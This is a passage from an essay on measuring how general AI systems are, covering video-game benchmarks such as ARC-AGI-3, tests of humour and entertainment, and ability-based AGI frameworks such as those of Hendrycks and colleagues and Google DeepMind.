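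That 8.5 per cent combines very different results. On 30 to 40 per cent of the games, the models scored less than 1 per cent of the human median. On most of the others they scored between 10 and 30 per cent, and on a handful of easy games they beat the median person. Some failures were elementary. In a puzzle about sorting coloured liquids into tubes, GPT-5.2 repeatedly tried to pour one colour onto another, which the rules forbid. In an imitation of Angry Birds, it sometimes fired away from the target.

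The limits in the formula can substantially change the overall score. Suppose a model has an overall score of 8.5 but got no points in a third of the games. Each of those games counts as 1, the lower limit. If the lower limit were 0.1 instead, the same play would give an overall score of about 4.

The upper limit is also very loose. A program that scored a hundred times the human median on half the games and nothing on the other half would have a geometric mean of √(10,000 × 1) = 100, which is the human level. If each game's score were capped at 100, the program would score 10. This hardly matters so far because the models seldom beat people, but it would matter if they started to.

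### What the filter and the pauses changed

The filter removed long games and games that depend on knowledge, and the remaining hundred require little memory. Annotators rated each game from 0 to 5 for how much it required each of seven abilities. The average was 0.20 for memory and 0.95 for planning, compared with 2.23 for visual processing. Ying and colleagues report that the models did particularly badly at games that need memory, but this finding is shaky because there are so few such games. Chess would probably have failed the filter, since few people finish a game in two minutes and playing well takes years of study.

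It is hard to tell whether the filter favoured people or machines. It removed games that reward knowledge, which is a strength of language models because their training data includes a great deal about famous games. It also removed long games, in which a player has to remember what happened an hour ago, and models may be weak at that.

The pauses give a model unlimited time to think about each second of play, which a person doesn't have. But the model has to choose a full second of key presses before seeing what the first one did. Slow reactions don't explain most of the gap, because the models still scored only 5.9 to 8.2 per cent on games that need little timing, such as puzzles.

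All seven models date from 2025, so the 8.5 per cent shouldn't be taken to describe AI in late 2026. The researchers later ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the ten public games using Anthropic's Claude Code software, and it scored 12.46. Opus 4.5 had scored 5.91 on those games in the original harness. Both the model and the software around it changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the higher score.

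The researchers also compared their ranking of the seven models with a widely used index that combines other benchmarks, and found a rank correlation of 0.94. This estimate is rough because it rests on only seven models. If it holds, the games add little to what other benchmarks already show about which model is best. The useful new information is how far below people all seven models scored.

### Games that nobody has practised

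Ying and colleagues chose games that people already like. For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, set up a studio to invent 135 games designed not to resemble existing ones. Players see a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. They aren't told the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and colours don't have their usual meanings, such as green for "go". The games are turn-based, so fast reactions don't help.

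The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the human standard for a level is h actions and the AI takes a actions, it scores (h/a)² on that level, up to a limit slightly above 1. Later levels count for more, with weights running from 1 to 5 in a five-level game. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for extra actions. A system that finishes all five levels but takes twice the standard number of actions on each scores 25 per cent. A system that matches the standard on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent. An evaluator who cared mainly about finishing the game would rank the first system higher.

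ARC Prize reports that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, which is true of people collectively. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two completed it, though for many games six or more did. If exactly four of the ten testers completed each game, the average tester would complete only 40 per cent of the games they tried. The standard for each level is the median performance among those who completed it, so players who gave up don't lower it. ARC-AGI-3 therefore compares AI with a typical successful player, who is better at the games than the typical person.

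### From 0.50 per cent to 100

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes, while the Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

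ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Memory apparently affected the score more than reasoning effort did.

An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown the same sensitivity. According to The Decoder, it scored 7.8 per cent in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol completed all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning. Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which exaggerates the improvement because the two scores come from different harnesses. TNW points this out in *OpenAI’s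 AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admits making the same mistake.

It may be fair to let a model keep its own reasoning, but it is less fair to write a strategy for it. Before the launch, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game with a harness, special software that researchers had built after studying a few of the public games, and 0.0 per cent without it. On a different game, it scored 0.0 per cent with or without the harness. The harness contained ideas that happened to suit the first game but not the second, so the 97.1 per cent partly reflected the researchers' intelligence.

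Astra, running in the adapter, needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46 per cent in October, followed in November by Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and GPT-6.2 at 100. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, so these scores shouldn't be compared directly with Astra's 62.7. If they come from the companies' own adapters, the best score has hardly changed since September.

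Some smaller models still score close to zero on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 89.0 per cent of the original ARC puzzles but scored 2.82 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 and 2.55 per cent on the same two tests. Anyone who treated the original puzzles as a general test of handling new problems would have badly overestimated both models.

### Learning to play or training for the test

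A rise from 0.50 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in eight months could mean that models have become much better at learning unfamiliar games. It could also mean that companies have trained them on so many similar games that the ones in the test are no longer unfamiliar.

*ARC-AGI-3* explains how the second thing can happen. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles like the public ones and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, and trains the model on the correct ones, perhaps millions of times. The Foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number codes for colours while solving a puzzle, although nobody had told it the codes or which benchmark it was taking.

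The Foundation tried to prevent a repetition by making the private games, which produce the official scores, harder than the public ones and giving them different mechanics. This protects against a model that has memorised the public games, but less well against one that has practised on a huge variety of invented grid games. Running the newest models on AI GameStore's ninety private games would help to show whether they have become good at learning games in general or have mostly practised grid games. In the first case they should score far above 8.5 per cent, while in the second they should still struggle with Angry Birds.

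Even if the improvement is entirely real, it applies to a narrow kind of game. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive but expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks.

The games are also short. Most people who solve an ARC-AGI-3 game need only a few minutes, whereas many people spend weeks on a video game they like. The games researcher Julian Togelius and his colleagues have proposed that a model should play and win the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store. That test would include many of the long games that AI GameStore's filter removed. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, an average gamer usually works out even completely new mechanics in under ten hours.

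Epoch AI has tested models on a long board game, Earthborne Rangers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did better than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started from a higher level. Epoch found no evidence that the newer models were better at learning as they played. These models are all older than Astra, so the finding may already be out of date. Evaluators should still record scores throughout a long game, because a final score doesn't show whether a player learned a lot or was already good at the start.

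### A video game and a model car

Some definitions of AGI include leisure activities. On the forecasting site Metaculus, people predict when AI will reach two levels of generality. The conditions for the lower level include playing a video game, and those for the higher level include assembling a model car, which is mostly a hobby.

Because these items are conditions, they count for more than they would in an average. A system that can't assemble the car doesn't qualify, however well it does at everything else. Assembling the car also requires hands and eyes, which AI GameStore and ARC-AGI-3 leave out, and following a kit's instructions is at least a little like putting together furniture or cooking from a recipe.

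However, a company could train a robot for this one hobby, and the robot might still be unable to assemble a bookcase. Keeping the kit secret until the day of the test would make such narrow training harder, but forecasters would then know less about what they were predicting.

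## Does amusing people, or being amused, count?

Besides playing games, people spend their leisure time watching television, listening to music, reading novels and making each other laugh. "Entertainment" here covers three activities that should be treated separately. Making is producing something that amuses or moves people, such as a joke, a song or a story. Following is understanding what someone else has made, for example by keeping track of a film's plot. Enjoying is getting pleasure from it.

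The payroll clerk does all three on her Tuesday. She makes her son laugh at dinner with an impression of his headmaster, guesses an hour into her film that the sister is the thief, and has a nice time. It's much harder to say what a tester would score about her enjoyment.

### Does it take intelligence to be funny?

In *Humor ability reveals intelligence, predicts mating success, and is higher in males*, Greengross and Miller (2011) gave 400 University of New Mexico students a vocabulary test and Raven's matrices, a short test of abstract reasoning with patterns. The students also had ten minutes to write as many funny captions as they could for three New Yorker cartoons with the captions removed. Six student judges rated each caption from 1 to 7 without knowing anything about its writer.

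Humour scores correlated 0.38 with vocabulary and 0.25 with Raven's matrices, which account for about 14 and 6 per cent respectively of the variation in how funny the students were. Noise in the tests and ratings lowers these correlations. In a statistical model that corrects for it, intelligence and humour correlated 0.67 among men and 0.51 among women. But the model's measure of intelligence is based on only two tests and mostly reflects vocabulary, so these higher correlations may partly reflect that people who know more words write better captions.

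Earlier studies found similar results. According to Greengross and Miller, one study of 147 people, including Harvard graduate students and volunteers from Central Park, found correlations of 0.31 to 0.52 between vocabulary and writing funny lines. Another study asked 185 Californian students to answer funny emails, describe comic characters and draw pictures. It found correlations of only 0.12 to 0.23 between humor and scores on Raven's matrices. Its lead researcher, Daniel Howrigan, warned in the University of Colorado's *Survival of the funniest* that "by no means is this saying humor is intelligence."

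These correlations are modest, but so is the one between general mental ability and job performance. Anyone who counts ordinary jobs as activities that draw on intelligence can hardly exclude jokes on the grounds that their link to intelligence is too weak.

The link may also depend on who is being funny. Greengross (2009) compared students with comedians and found that the comedians were funnier on average, but that humour correlated with intelligence only among the students. Comedians have practised for years and most of the unfunny ones have presumably quit, which could weaken the correlation as it does among tournament chess players.

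All this evidence comes from people working alone at a set task. Driebe (2021) pointed out that no study had tested whether more intelligent people are funnier in live interactions. The clerk's impression of the headmaster depends on her timing and on knowing what her son finds ridiculous, and a caption contest tests neither. Greengross and Miller thought it reasonable to assume that people who are funny on paper are also funny in person. They also had a good reason for using paper, because people seem funnier when they are attractive or have high status, and blind ratings remove that effect.

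### Giving the same test to a machine

A language model could take the caption test, but two of its rules would have to change. One is the age of the cartoons. Greengross and Miller used cartoons that were at least a year old so that students would be less likely to remember them. But a language model is more likely to have seen the best captions from older contests, because those have had more time to spread across the internet and into training data. Testers would need unpublished cartoons.

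The other rule concerns how many attempts count. Most captions got the lowest rating, and even the funniest students wrote only a few that were moderately funny, so the researchers scored each student on the caption that each judge liked best. The students wrote about 3.5 captions per cartoon. If one caption in fifty is funny, a student who writes three or four has roughly a 7 per cent chance of producing a funny one, while a program that writes 500 is almost certain to. Testers could instead let each contestant submit a single caption. The program would then have to pick its best joke, as a comedian does when she decides what to keep in her act.

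Differences in taste are less of an obstacle to measuring humor than they seem, because averaging over more judges cancels out much of the disagreement. Greengross and Miller report a reliability of 0.72 for their six judges together, which implies a correlation of only about 0.3 between any two of them. With 24 similar judges, the reliability would be about 0.91.

An average rating can still be the wrong measure. A comedian whom everyone rates 4 out of 7 has the same average as one whom half the audience rates 7 and the other half rates 1. The second comedian will probably sell more tickets, because the people who dislike her can stay at home. The choice of judges matters too, since jokes that students like may not amuse pensioners. And because most people's captions weren't funny, a system could probably match the median student while seldom making anyone laugh. If the human reference group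 were professional comedians, nearly all people would fail the test, as would the machine.

### Songs, stories and the name on the cover

Sales are another standard for songs and novels. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked some of them when AI could write a song good enough for the US Top 40, or fiction good enough for the New York Times best-seller list. Another question asked when AI could produce a song that experienced listeners couldn't distinguish from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift. Respondents thought there was at least an even chance that this imitation would be feasible within ten years.

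These questions set very different standards. A system could pass the Taylor Swift test, which most professional songwriters would fail, without any original musical ideas. Reaching the Top 40 depends on fame and marketing as well as on the song. The survey's wording, "good enough to reach", sensibly excludes fame and marketing, but then somebody has to judge whether an unknown song is good enough, which is again a matter of taste.

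People already buy AI-made entertainment. In *AI as Entertainment*, Kommers and Holtzman (2026) mention an AI-generated country song that topped a US Billboard chart, and consider it increasingly unclear whether the typical reader still prefers fiction written by people. The song's success is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Billboard publishes many charts and some take far fewer listeners to top than others. Topping a chart also doesn't show whether the same listeners would have preferred a song by a human if they had heard both without knowing who made them.

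A blind comparison would address this. Researchers could commission stories of the same length on the same subjects from people and from a model, remove the names and ask readers which of each pair they prefer. They could then show the pairs to other readers with the names attached. If readers choose the model's story 50 per cent of the time without names and 35 per cent with them, the model writes as well as those people, by these readers' taste, and the 15-point drop shows how much the readers care about having a human author.

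That preference needn't be a prejudice. Someone who reads a memoir about losing a child wants to know how a person lived through it, and would feel cheated to learn that nobody had. Few people care as much about who thought of a pun. A comparison of ability should use the blind result, but a publisher deciding whether to replace its novelists needs the result from readers who were told who or what wrote each text.

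### Following a film

Following a plot seems easier to score, because a plot has facts to check answers against. A tester can stop the film after an hour and ask who has the letter, who knows she has it, and why her brother lied about it. The tester can also ask the viewer to guess the ending, which takes more than describing what is on the screen.

Many video questions for AI are much simpler than this. Kommers and Holtzman describe a perception test with questions such as whether someone put a teabag inside a cup or next to it, which a system can answer from a few seconds of video. To follow a murder mystery, a system might have to remember the teabag for ninety minutes and then realise that the tea was poisoned. Answering the short question is little evidence that a system can follow the mystery, so a test of following films has to use whole films.

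Famous films cause the same trouble as old cartoons, since a model may have read the plot in reviews. One check is to ask the questions without showing the film. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent correctly with the film and 65 per cent without it, while people who have never heard of the film get 85 per cent with it and 30 per cent without it. Seeing the film added 55 points to the people's score and only 15 to the model's, a difference that would be missed by comparing only the 80 and the 85. This comparison still isn't quite fair, because a model that already knows most of the answers has little room to improve. Using an unreleased film would avoid the problem.

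Nearly every adult can easily follow an ordinary film, even though it requires keeping track of what each character wants and wrongly believes, often from only a glance or a pause.

Questions can also test how well someone understands a poem. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) imagined an examiner questioning a machine about a sonnet it had written, which began by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine says that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. A program that had merely copied a good sonnet would struggle to answer such questions. Testers could question a model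 about its own jokes in the same way to find out whether it understands them.

### Strawberries and cream

In the same paper, Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including having a sense of humour and enjoying strawberries and cream. He thought that someone might possibly build a machine that enjoyed the dish, but that "any attempt to make one do so would be idiotic". He thought the inability to enjoy it mattered because it contributes to other inabilities. For example, it makes it harder for a person and a machine to be friendly in the way two people can be.

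Enjoyment doesn't seem to be an achievement, so nobody can fail at it. A man who dislikes strawberries hasn't got anything wrong. A woman who becomes depressed may take no pleasure in films for months but still follow their plots as well as ever. If we weighted activities by their share of waking hours in the American time-use survey and scored television by how much she enjoyed it, her generality score G would fall from 1 to about 0.83, although she could still do everything she could before.

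The case for counting enjoyment is that it guides what people choose and learn. A child who loves puns makes hundreds of bad ones and gradually gets better. A comedian often knows which line to keep because it made her laugh when she thought of it. Without enjoyment, people have little reason to practise, and a machine that enjoys nothing might lack something that drives much of human learning.

But if enjoyment matters because it helps people write better jokes, then a test of joke-writing already measures the benefit. Engineers can give a machine a substitute for enjoyment, such as a second program trained on people's ratings to predict which captions they will like. If the substitute works badly, perhaps by always choosing the safest joke, judges will give the captions lower marks. Scoring enjoyment separately would then penalise the machine twice for the same weakness.

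Some people care about the feeling itself. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, whom Turing quotes, said in 1949 that a machine would have to write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" before we could agree that it equalled a brain. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same would apply to other people, but we follow the polite convention that everyone thinks. This reply doesn't prove that machines could feel anything, and Turing didn't claim that it did. A language model that has learned from what people write can describe the taste of strawberries and cream with great enthusiasm, so its own report gives an evaluator poor evidence either way, and a score for enjoyment wouldn't mean much.

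An evaluator who leaves out enjoyment should probably also remove most of television's weight, since most people watch it for pleasure. If the evaluator scores television only by how well the viewer follows it but still weights it by hours, questions about plots will count for 17 per cent of waking life, compared with 13 per cent for all household activities.

### What do evaluators measure now?

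Kommers (Alan Turing Institute) and Holtzman (University of Chicago) argue that evaluators have hardly begun to ask whether AI entertains people well. They say researchers measure both the benefits and the harms of AI's intelligence, but almost exclusively the harms of its cultural performance. They define cultural performance as keeping to the norms of a particular setting or agreeing with people's subjective judgements. They base their claim on a rough sorting of evaluation methods that other researchers had surveyed, and acknowledge exceptions.

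Tests of moral reasoning are one of their examples. These tests check whether a system departs from what most people consider acceptable, and don't look for unusual moral insight. If testers treated jokes the same way, they would check them only for offensive content. A program that answered every request for a joke with a remark about the weather would then get full marks, and its generality score would include a performance of 1 for an activity it can't do.

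The paper also collects figures on how much people already use AI for amusement:

| Who took part | What they reported |
|---|---|
| 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 | 73% had used an AI companion, and the most common reason for using one was that "it's entertaining" (30%) |
| 1,000 UK children aged 9 to 17 | A quarter used chatbots just for fun or escapism |
| 2,028 UK residents | 33% had used AI in the past year for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or something else without a practical aim |

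These surveys measure different things. Someone who talks to a chatbot after a bereavement belongs in the 33 per cent but isn't looking for amusement. In another study the paper cites, people used an AI system daily for five weeks, and their motivation to use AI for entertainment rose by about 30 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for practical purposes. These figures are based on what people said about their motives and don't measure how they spent their time.

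Even perfect figures on use would be weak evidence of ability, because a machine with no skill, such as a slot machine, can keep people occupied for hours. Kommers and Holtzman have a similar worry about social media, where companies promoted whatever kept people on the site because that was easy to measure. They want evaluators to look for "thick entertainment", which helps people make sense of their lives and connect with others. The name comes from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who argued that explaining what a gesture or ritual means requires describing its social setting.

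They suggest some qualities to look for, though not a finished measure. One is friction, the resistance a reader meets in a demanding novel but not in an endlessly agreeable chatbot. Another is ambiguity, which leaves the audience something to interpret. They also distinguish what people think of an experience at the time from what they think of it later. Researchers could test this last idea quite easily by asking readers to rate stories on the night and again a month later. If one story scored 8 out of 10 and then 3, and another scored 6 both times, a count of clicks or the immediate ratings would favour the first story, but the later ratings would favour the second.

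Kommers and Holtzman write that people use their intelligence to tell stories and jokes and to bond with friends, so the paper doesn't imply that entertaining people is an alternative to intelligence. They do often contrast the two, and suggest that AI's main effect may come from amusing people or helping them pass the time rather than from intelligent behaviour. But the contrast they need is between two purposes, getting work done and amusing people. The same ability can serve both, as when a lawyer uses her skill at guessing what a jury is thinking to tell a good story at dinner.

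### Jurors, performers and friends

Some activities seem to require a human, however capable the machine. In their survey, Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but told respondents to ignore "aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous". Their only example was being accepted as a jury member.

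The instruction excludes only aspects of tasks, not whole tasks. The law may accept only people as jurors, but weighing the evidence and arguing with eleven other jurors remain in the comparison. Testers could give a model a trial transcript and have it deliberate with people in writing.

The researchers' question about jobs contained the same instruction, so the exclusion alone can't explain why they gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task by 2047 but of doing every occupation only by 2116. The research group AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*), and the dates moved to 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap in their results. One possible cause is that people answering the question about occupations first had to think of a job that would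 be among the last to be automated. That may have brought to mind jobs, such as priest or nanny, that many people would want a human to do even if machines could do them.

Live performance is paid work, so the definition covers it. Audiences pay partly to see a person do something difficult that could go wrong, but the instruction excludes that part. What remains of a concert pianist's performance is mainly the sound, which a good recording can already supply. A stand-up comedian also has to notice when the back row stops laughing and change the next joke. Nothing about this ability is intrinsically human, so it should stay in the comparison even if machines turn out to be bad at it.

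Audiences don't always require a human performer. Kommers and Holtzman describe Neuro-sama, an AI-generated character on the streaming site Twitch, whose channel was for a time the most popular on the site and had 165,268 paying subscribers. Viewers pay to influence what the character does next. An evaluator who had excluded live performance as a purely human role would have missed this case.

Developers could also abuse the exclusion by claiming that people have an intrinsic advantage at whatever their system does badly. A blind comparison is again a useful check. If audiences like a system's jokes only when they don't know where the jokes came from, the system is at a disadvantage because it isn't human, but if they dislike the jokes either way, the system is bad at writing jokes.

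Friendship probably falls outside the survey's definition, because it isn't a job and the definition compares machines with human workers. A broader list of what people do would have to include it. Many parts of it can be tested, such as listening, remembering what a friend said last month and knowing when to offer advice. But a blind test of the whole relationship would defeat its purpose, because someone who found out after a year that a close friend was a program would feel deceived, however good the conversations had been.

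That person thought they had a friend who was glad to see them. Many people would say the same of their dog, so this isn't an advantage of being human, and an evaluator following the survey's instruction has no reason to ignore it. Being glad to see someone also depends on the capacity for enjoyment, which Turing thought it would be idiotic to build into a machine just so that it could enjoy a dessert.

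## Can a list of abilities replace a list of activities?

If evaluators measured the mental abilities behind jokes, films and jobs, they could stop arguing over whether each one counts. To follow a murder mystery, a viewer has to remember who had the letter and keep track of what each character believes. A lawyer listening to a witness does much the same. A system that was good at remembering and at working out what people believe should be able to follow both the film and the testimony.

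A list of abilities would be much shorter than a list of activities. People do thousands of different things, but psychologists group the abilities involved under ten or twenty headings. But someone still has to choose and weight the headings, then show that a system with all the abilities can do the activities.

### Ten abilities at 10 per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". It compares AI with one person rather than a whole economy, and it does not equate AGI with economic value, since the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent.

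The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists have drawn from about a century of test results. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, describes its three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow skills, such as remembering which unrelated things were paired. The middle level contains about 16 broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The top level is g, the factor that people's scores on different mental tests have in common.

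Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the middle level into ten abilities and give each one 10 points out of 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory (holding and using information for a moment) | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
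| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Newer models have replaced both models, so the scores reflect the state of AI in 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues thought at the time that no system was likely to reach 100 within a year. The zeros for storage mean that neither model could reliably learn something new and remember it in a later session, as a person can remember in the evening an address they heard that morning.

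Leisure appears in these tests without a separate decision to include it. The questions include who took credit for levitating a character in the film *Wicked* and which of two notes is higher. Hendrycks and colleagues write that understanding a film requires hearing, vision and working memory together. Parenting appears too, in a question about ways to get a reluctant child to go to school.

Anyone can do the scoring, because the definition describes kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions. The payroll clerk would probably lose marks on calculus, which is worth 2 points, and on the sample questions about the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every tested area, which is a much higher standard than "well-educated adult" suggests.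 I suspect that most graduates would miss it too.

### How much should the body count?

CHC theory also covers smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities such as touch and motor skill because they want to test the mind, not the limbs and sense organs. Their ten abilities don't cover smell either.

Their reason applies to a robot whose fingers are too weak to hold a knife. It applies less well to a robot that has good fingers but can't control them, because guiding a knife through an onion takes a great deal of processing, as Moravec pointed out. Testers could separate the two cases by letting a person operate the same robot from another room. If she can make soup using its hands and cameras and the AI can't, the AI's failure isn't due to the robot's hands.

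Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, go to the other extreme and give the body half of the generality score. LAPITHS is their framework for judging claims that AI models think like people. For generality, they give a system 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of five areas and calculate

generality = 0.5 × (average of number skills, reasoning, vision and language) + 0.5 × (senses and movement)

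They applied this to Centaur, a language model that other researchers had trained on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments to predict people's choices. Centaur scored 1 for number skills, reasoning and language, and 0 for vision and for senses and movement. That gives 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.375, which they report as 0.37. A system without a body can score at most 0.5 on this measure.

Da Pelo and colleagues justify the split by the importance of the body in human thinking. They want to measure how plausible a system is as a model of the human mind, not to define AGI, and generality makes up only a quarter of that larger score. Still, their weighting would halve GPT-5's score from 57 per cent to 28.5 if we used the 57 as the mental half and gave it 0 for the physical half.

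Giving senses and movement half the weight seems too much for a measure of general intelligence. A woman paralysed from the neck down who can see, hear and smell would get at best 0.5 for senses and movement, and so 0.75 overall. Few people would say she had lost a quarter of her intelligence. But if movement had no weight, a system could get a perfect score without being able to do most of what a cleaner or a toddler does.

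### Ten faculties and no total

Google DeepMind's framework includes movement and does away with the total. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or movements
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
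- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

They add two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which use several of the basic ones together.

Burnell and colleagues mention that touch and smell would be useful to a system that helps with cooking, but they leave out the details because it's unclear how much these senses matter for intelligent behaviour. Their list omits creativity because people disagree about what makes a creative work good. A joke would instead draw on several abilities that are on the list, including flexible thinking, knowledge of the world and social cognition.

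To use the framework, researchers would test a system on many private tasks for each faculty and have outsiders check the results. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. The system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of those adults it outperformed. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier proposals, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking solid comparisons with people. They had not yet made their own comparisons, because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition were scarce. DeepMind's announcement of the framework, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), also launched a public competition to build tests.

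If scores on the ten faculties aren't combined into a total, nobody has to weight the faculties against each other, but someone must still decide how many of them a system may be bad at. Burnell and colleagues write that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. If "lags behind" means scoring below the median, most people fail as well, so a machine that passed would be a better all-rounder than most of the adults it was compared with. If scores follow bell curves and any two faculties correlate at 0.5, only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, it would be one in 1,024.

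The problem of choosing weights also recurs within each faculty. Social cognition might include reading a face, taking turns in a conversation and noticing sarcasm, and someone has to combine those results into one score. Burnell and colleagues suggest either adding up the task results or fitting a statistical model, but don't choose between them.

The three groups agree that abilities are the right thing to measure, but they make quite different choices about what to include.

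| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Da Pelo and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Left out | Part of the physical half | Part of generation |
| Touch and smell | Left out | Part of the physical half | Mentioned but not detailed |
| Memory | 30% (three of the ten abilities) | Not in the generality score | One of ten faculties |
| Speed | 10% | Scored separately, by closeness to human speed | Measured separately |
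| Result | One total | One generality score | A percentile for each faculty |

### From a dinner party to its abilities

A list of abilities is more useful if we can also tell which of them an activity needs. According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), Tolan and colleagues did this in 2021. They took tasks from worker surveys, occupational databases and AI benchmarks, and marked whether each task needed each of 14 abilities. Describing jobs and AI tests by the same abilities let researchers see which benchmarks were relevant to which work.

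Zhou and colleagues replaced the yes or no with levels. They wrote 18 scales, most of them for mental abilities or kinds of knowledge. A 0 means a task doesn't need the ability at all, and a 5+ means it needs a great deal of it. A language model then used the scales to rate 16,108 test questions. For example, in a well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with numbers.

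The levels are useful because we can compare those a task needs with those a system has. If a system has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task needs 0, 4, 1 and 0, we should expect the system to fail because its second ability is too low, and its surplus in the third doesn't make up for that.

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to jobs. They asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how much each ability in a common set mattered for their work. The abilities fall into four families: memory, control of one's own thinking, understanding objects and space, and dealing with people. They argue that employees are good judges of what their own work requires but poor judges of what AI can do, and that the work changes more slowly than AI does.

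The same method should work for leisure, so suppose the payroll clerk has seven friends to dinner. Prunty and colleagues rate the demands of test questions from 0 to 5, where most adults could meet a demand rated 1 and only a small minority could meet one rated 5. Below, I use this scale to rate the dinner's demands on one ability from each family, though someone else's ratings could easily differ by a level.

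| Part of the evening | Remembering | Planning | Handling objects | Understanding guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a menu that suits a vegetarian and a guest with a nut allergy | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Getting three dishes ready for eight o'clock | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Carrying hot soup through a crowded kitchen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Steering the conversation away from a guest's divorce | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
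| Highest level needed | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Suppose an AI system is at level 5 for remembering, 4 for planning, 4 for understanding guests and 0 for handling objects. It meets all the demands that people would find hard, but it can't make or serve soup because it can't handle a pan or a bowl.

Carrying the soup rates only 1 because nearly every adult can do it. Prunty and colleagues make the same point about hiring. Employers can test applicants for specialist skills and assume they can see, reason and talk, because adults usually can, but they can't assume any ability in a machine.

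Asking people how much each ability matters can hide this problem. If the host gave handling objects 10 points out of 100, a simple weighted average would rate the system 90 per cent suitable, since it is good enough at everything else. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their importance ratings don't measure whether a system reaches the level a task needs. They recommend using the method to find promising uses of AI, which an organisation should then try out.

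A dinner party also involves a lot of small steps and, as with long freelance projects, each one is another chance to go wrong. Zhou and colleagues have a separate scale for this, because ten easy sums are no harder than one, but a person is more likely to get at least one of them wrong. (Fortunately, guests will forgive a missing napkin.)

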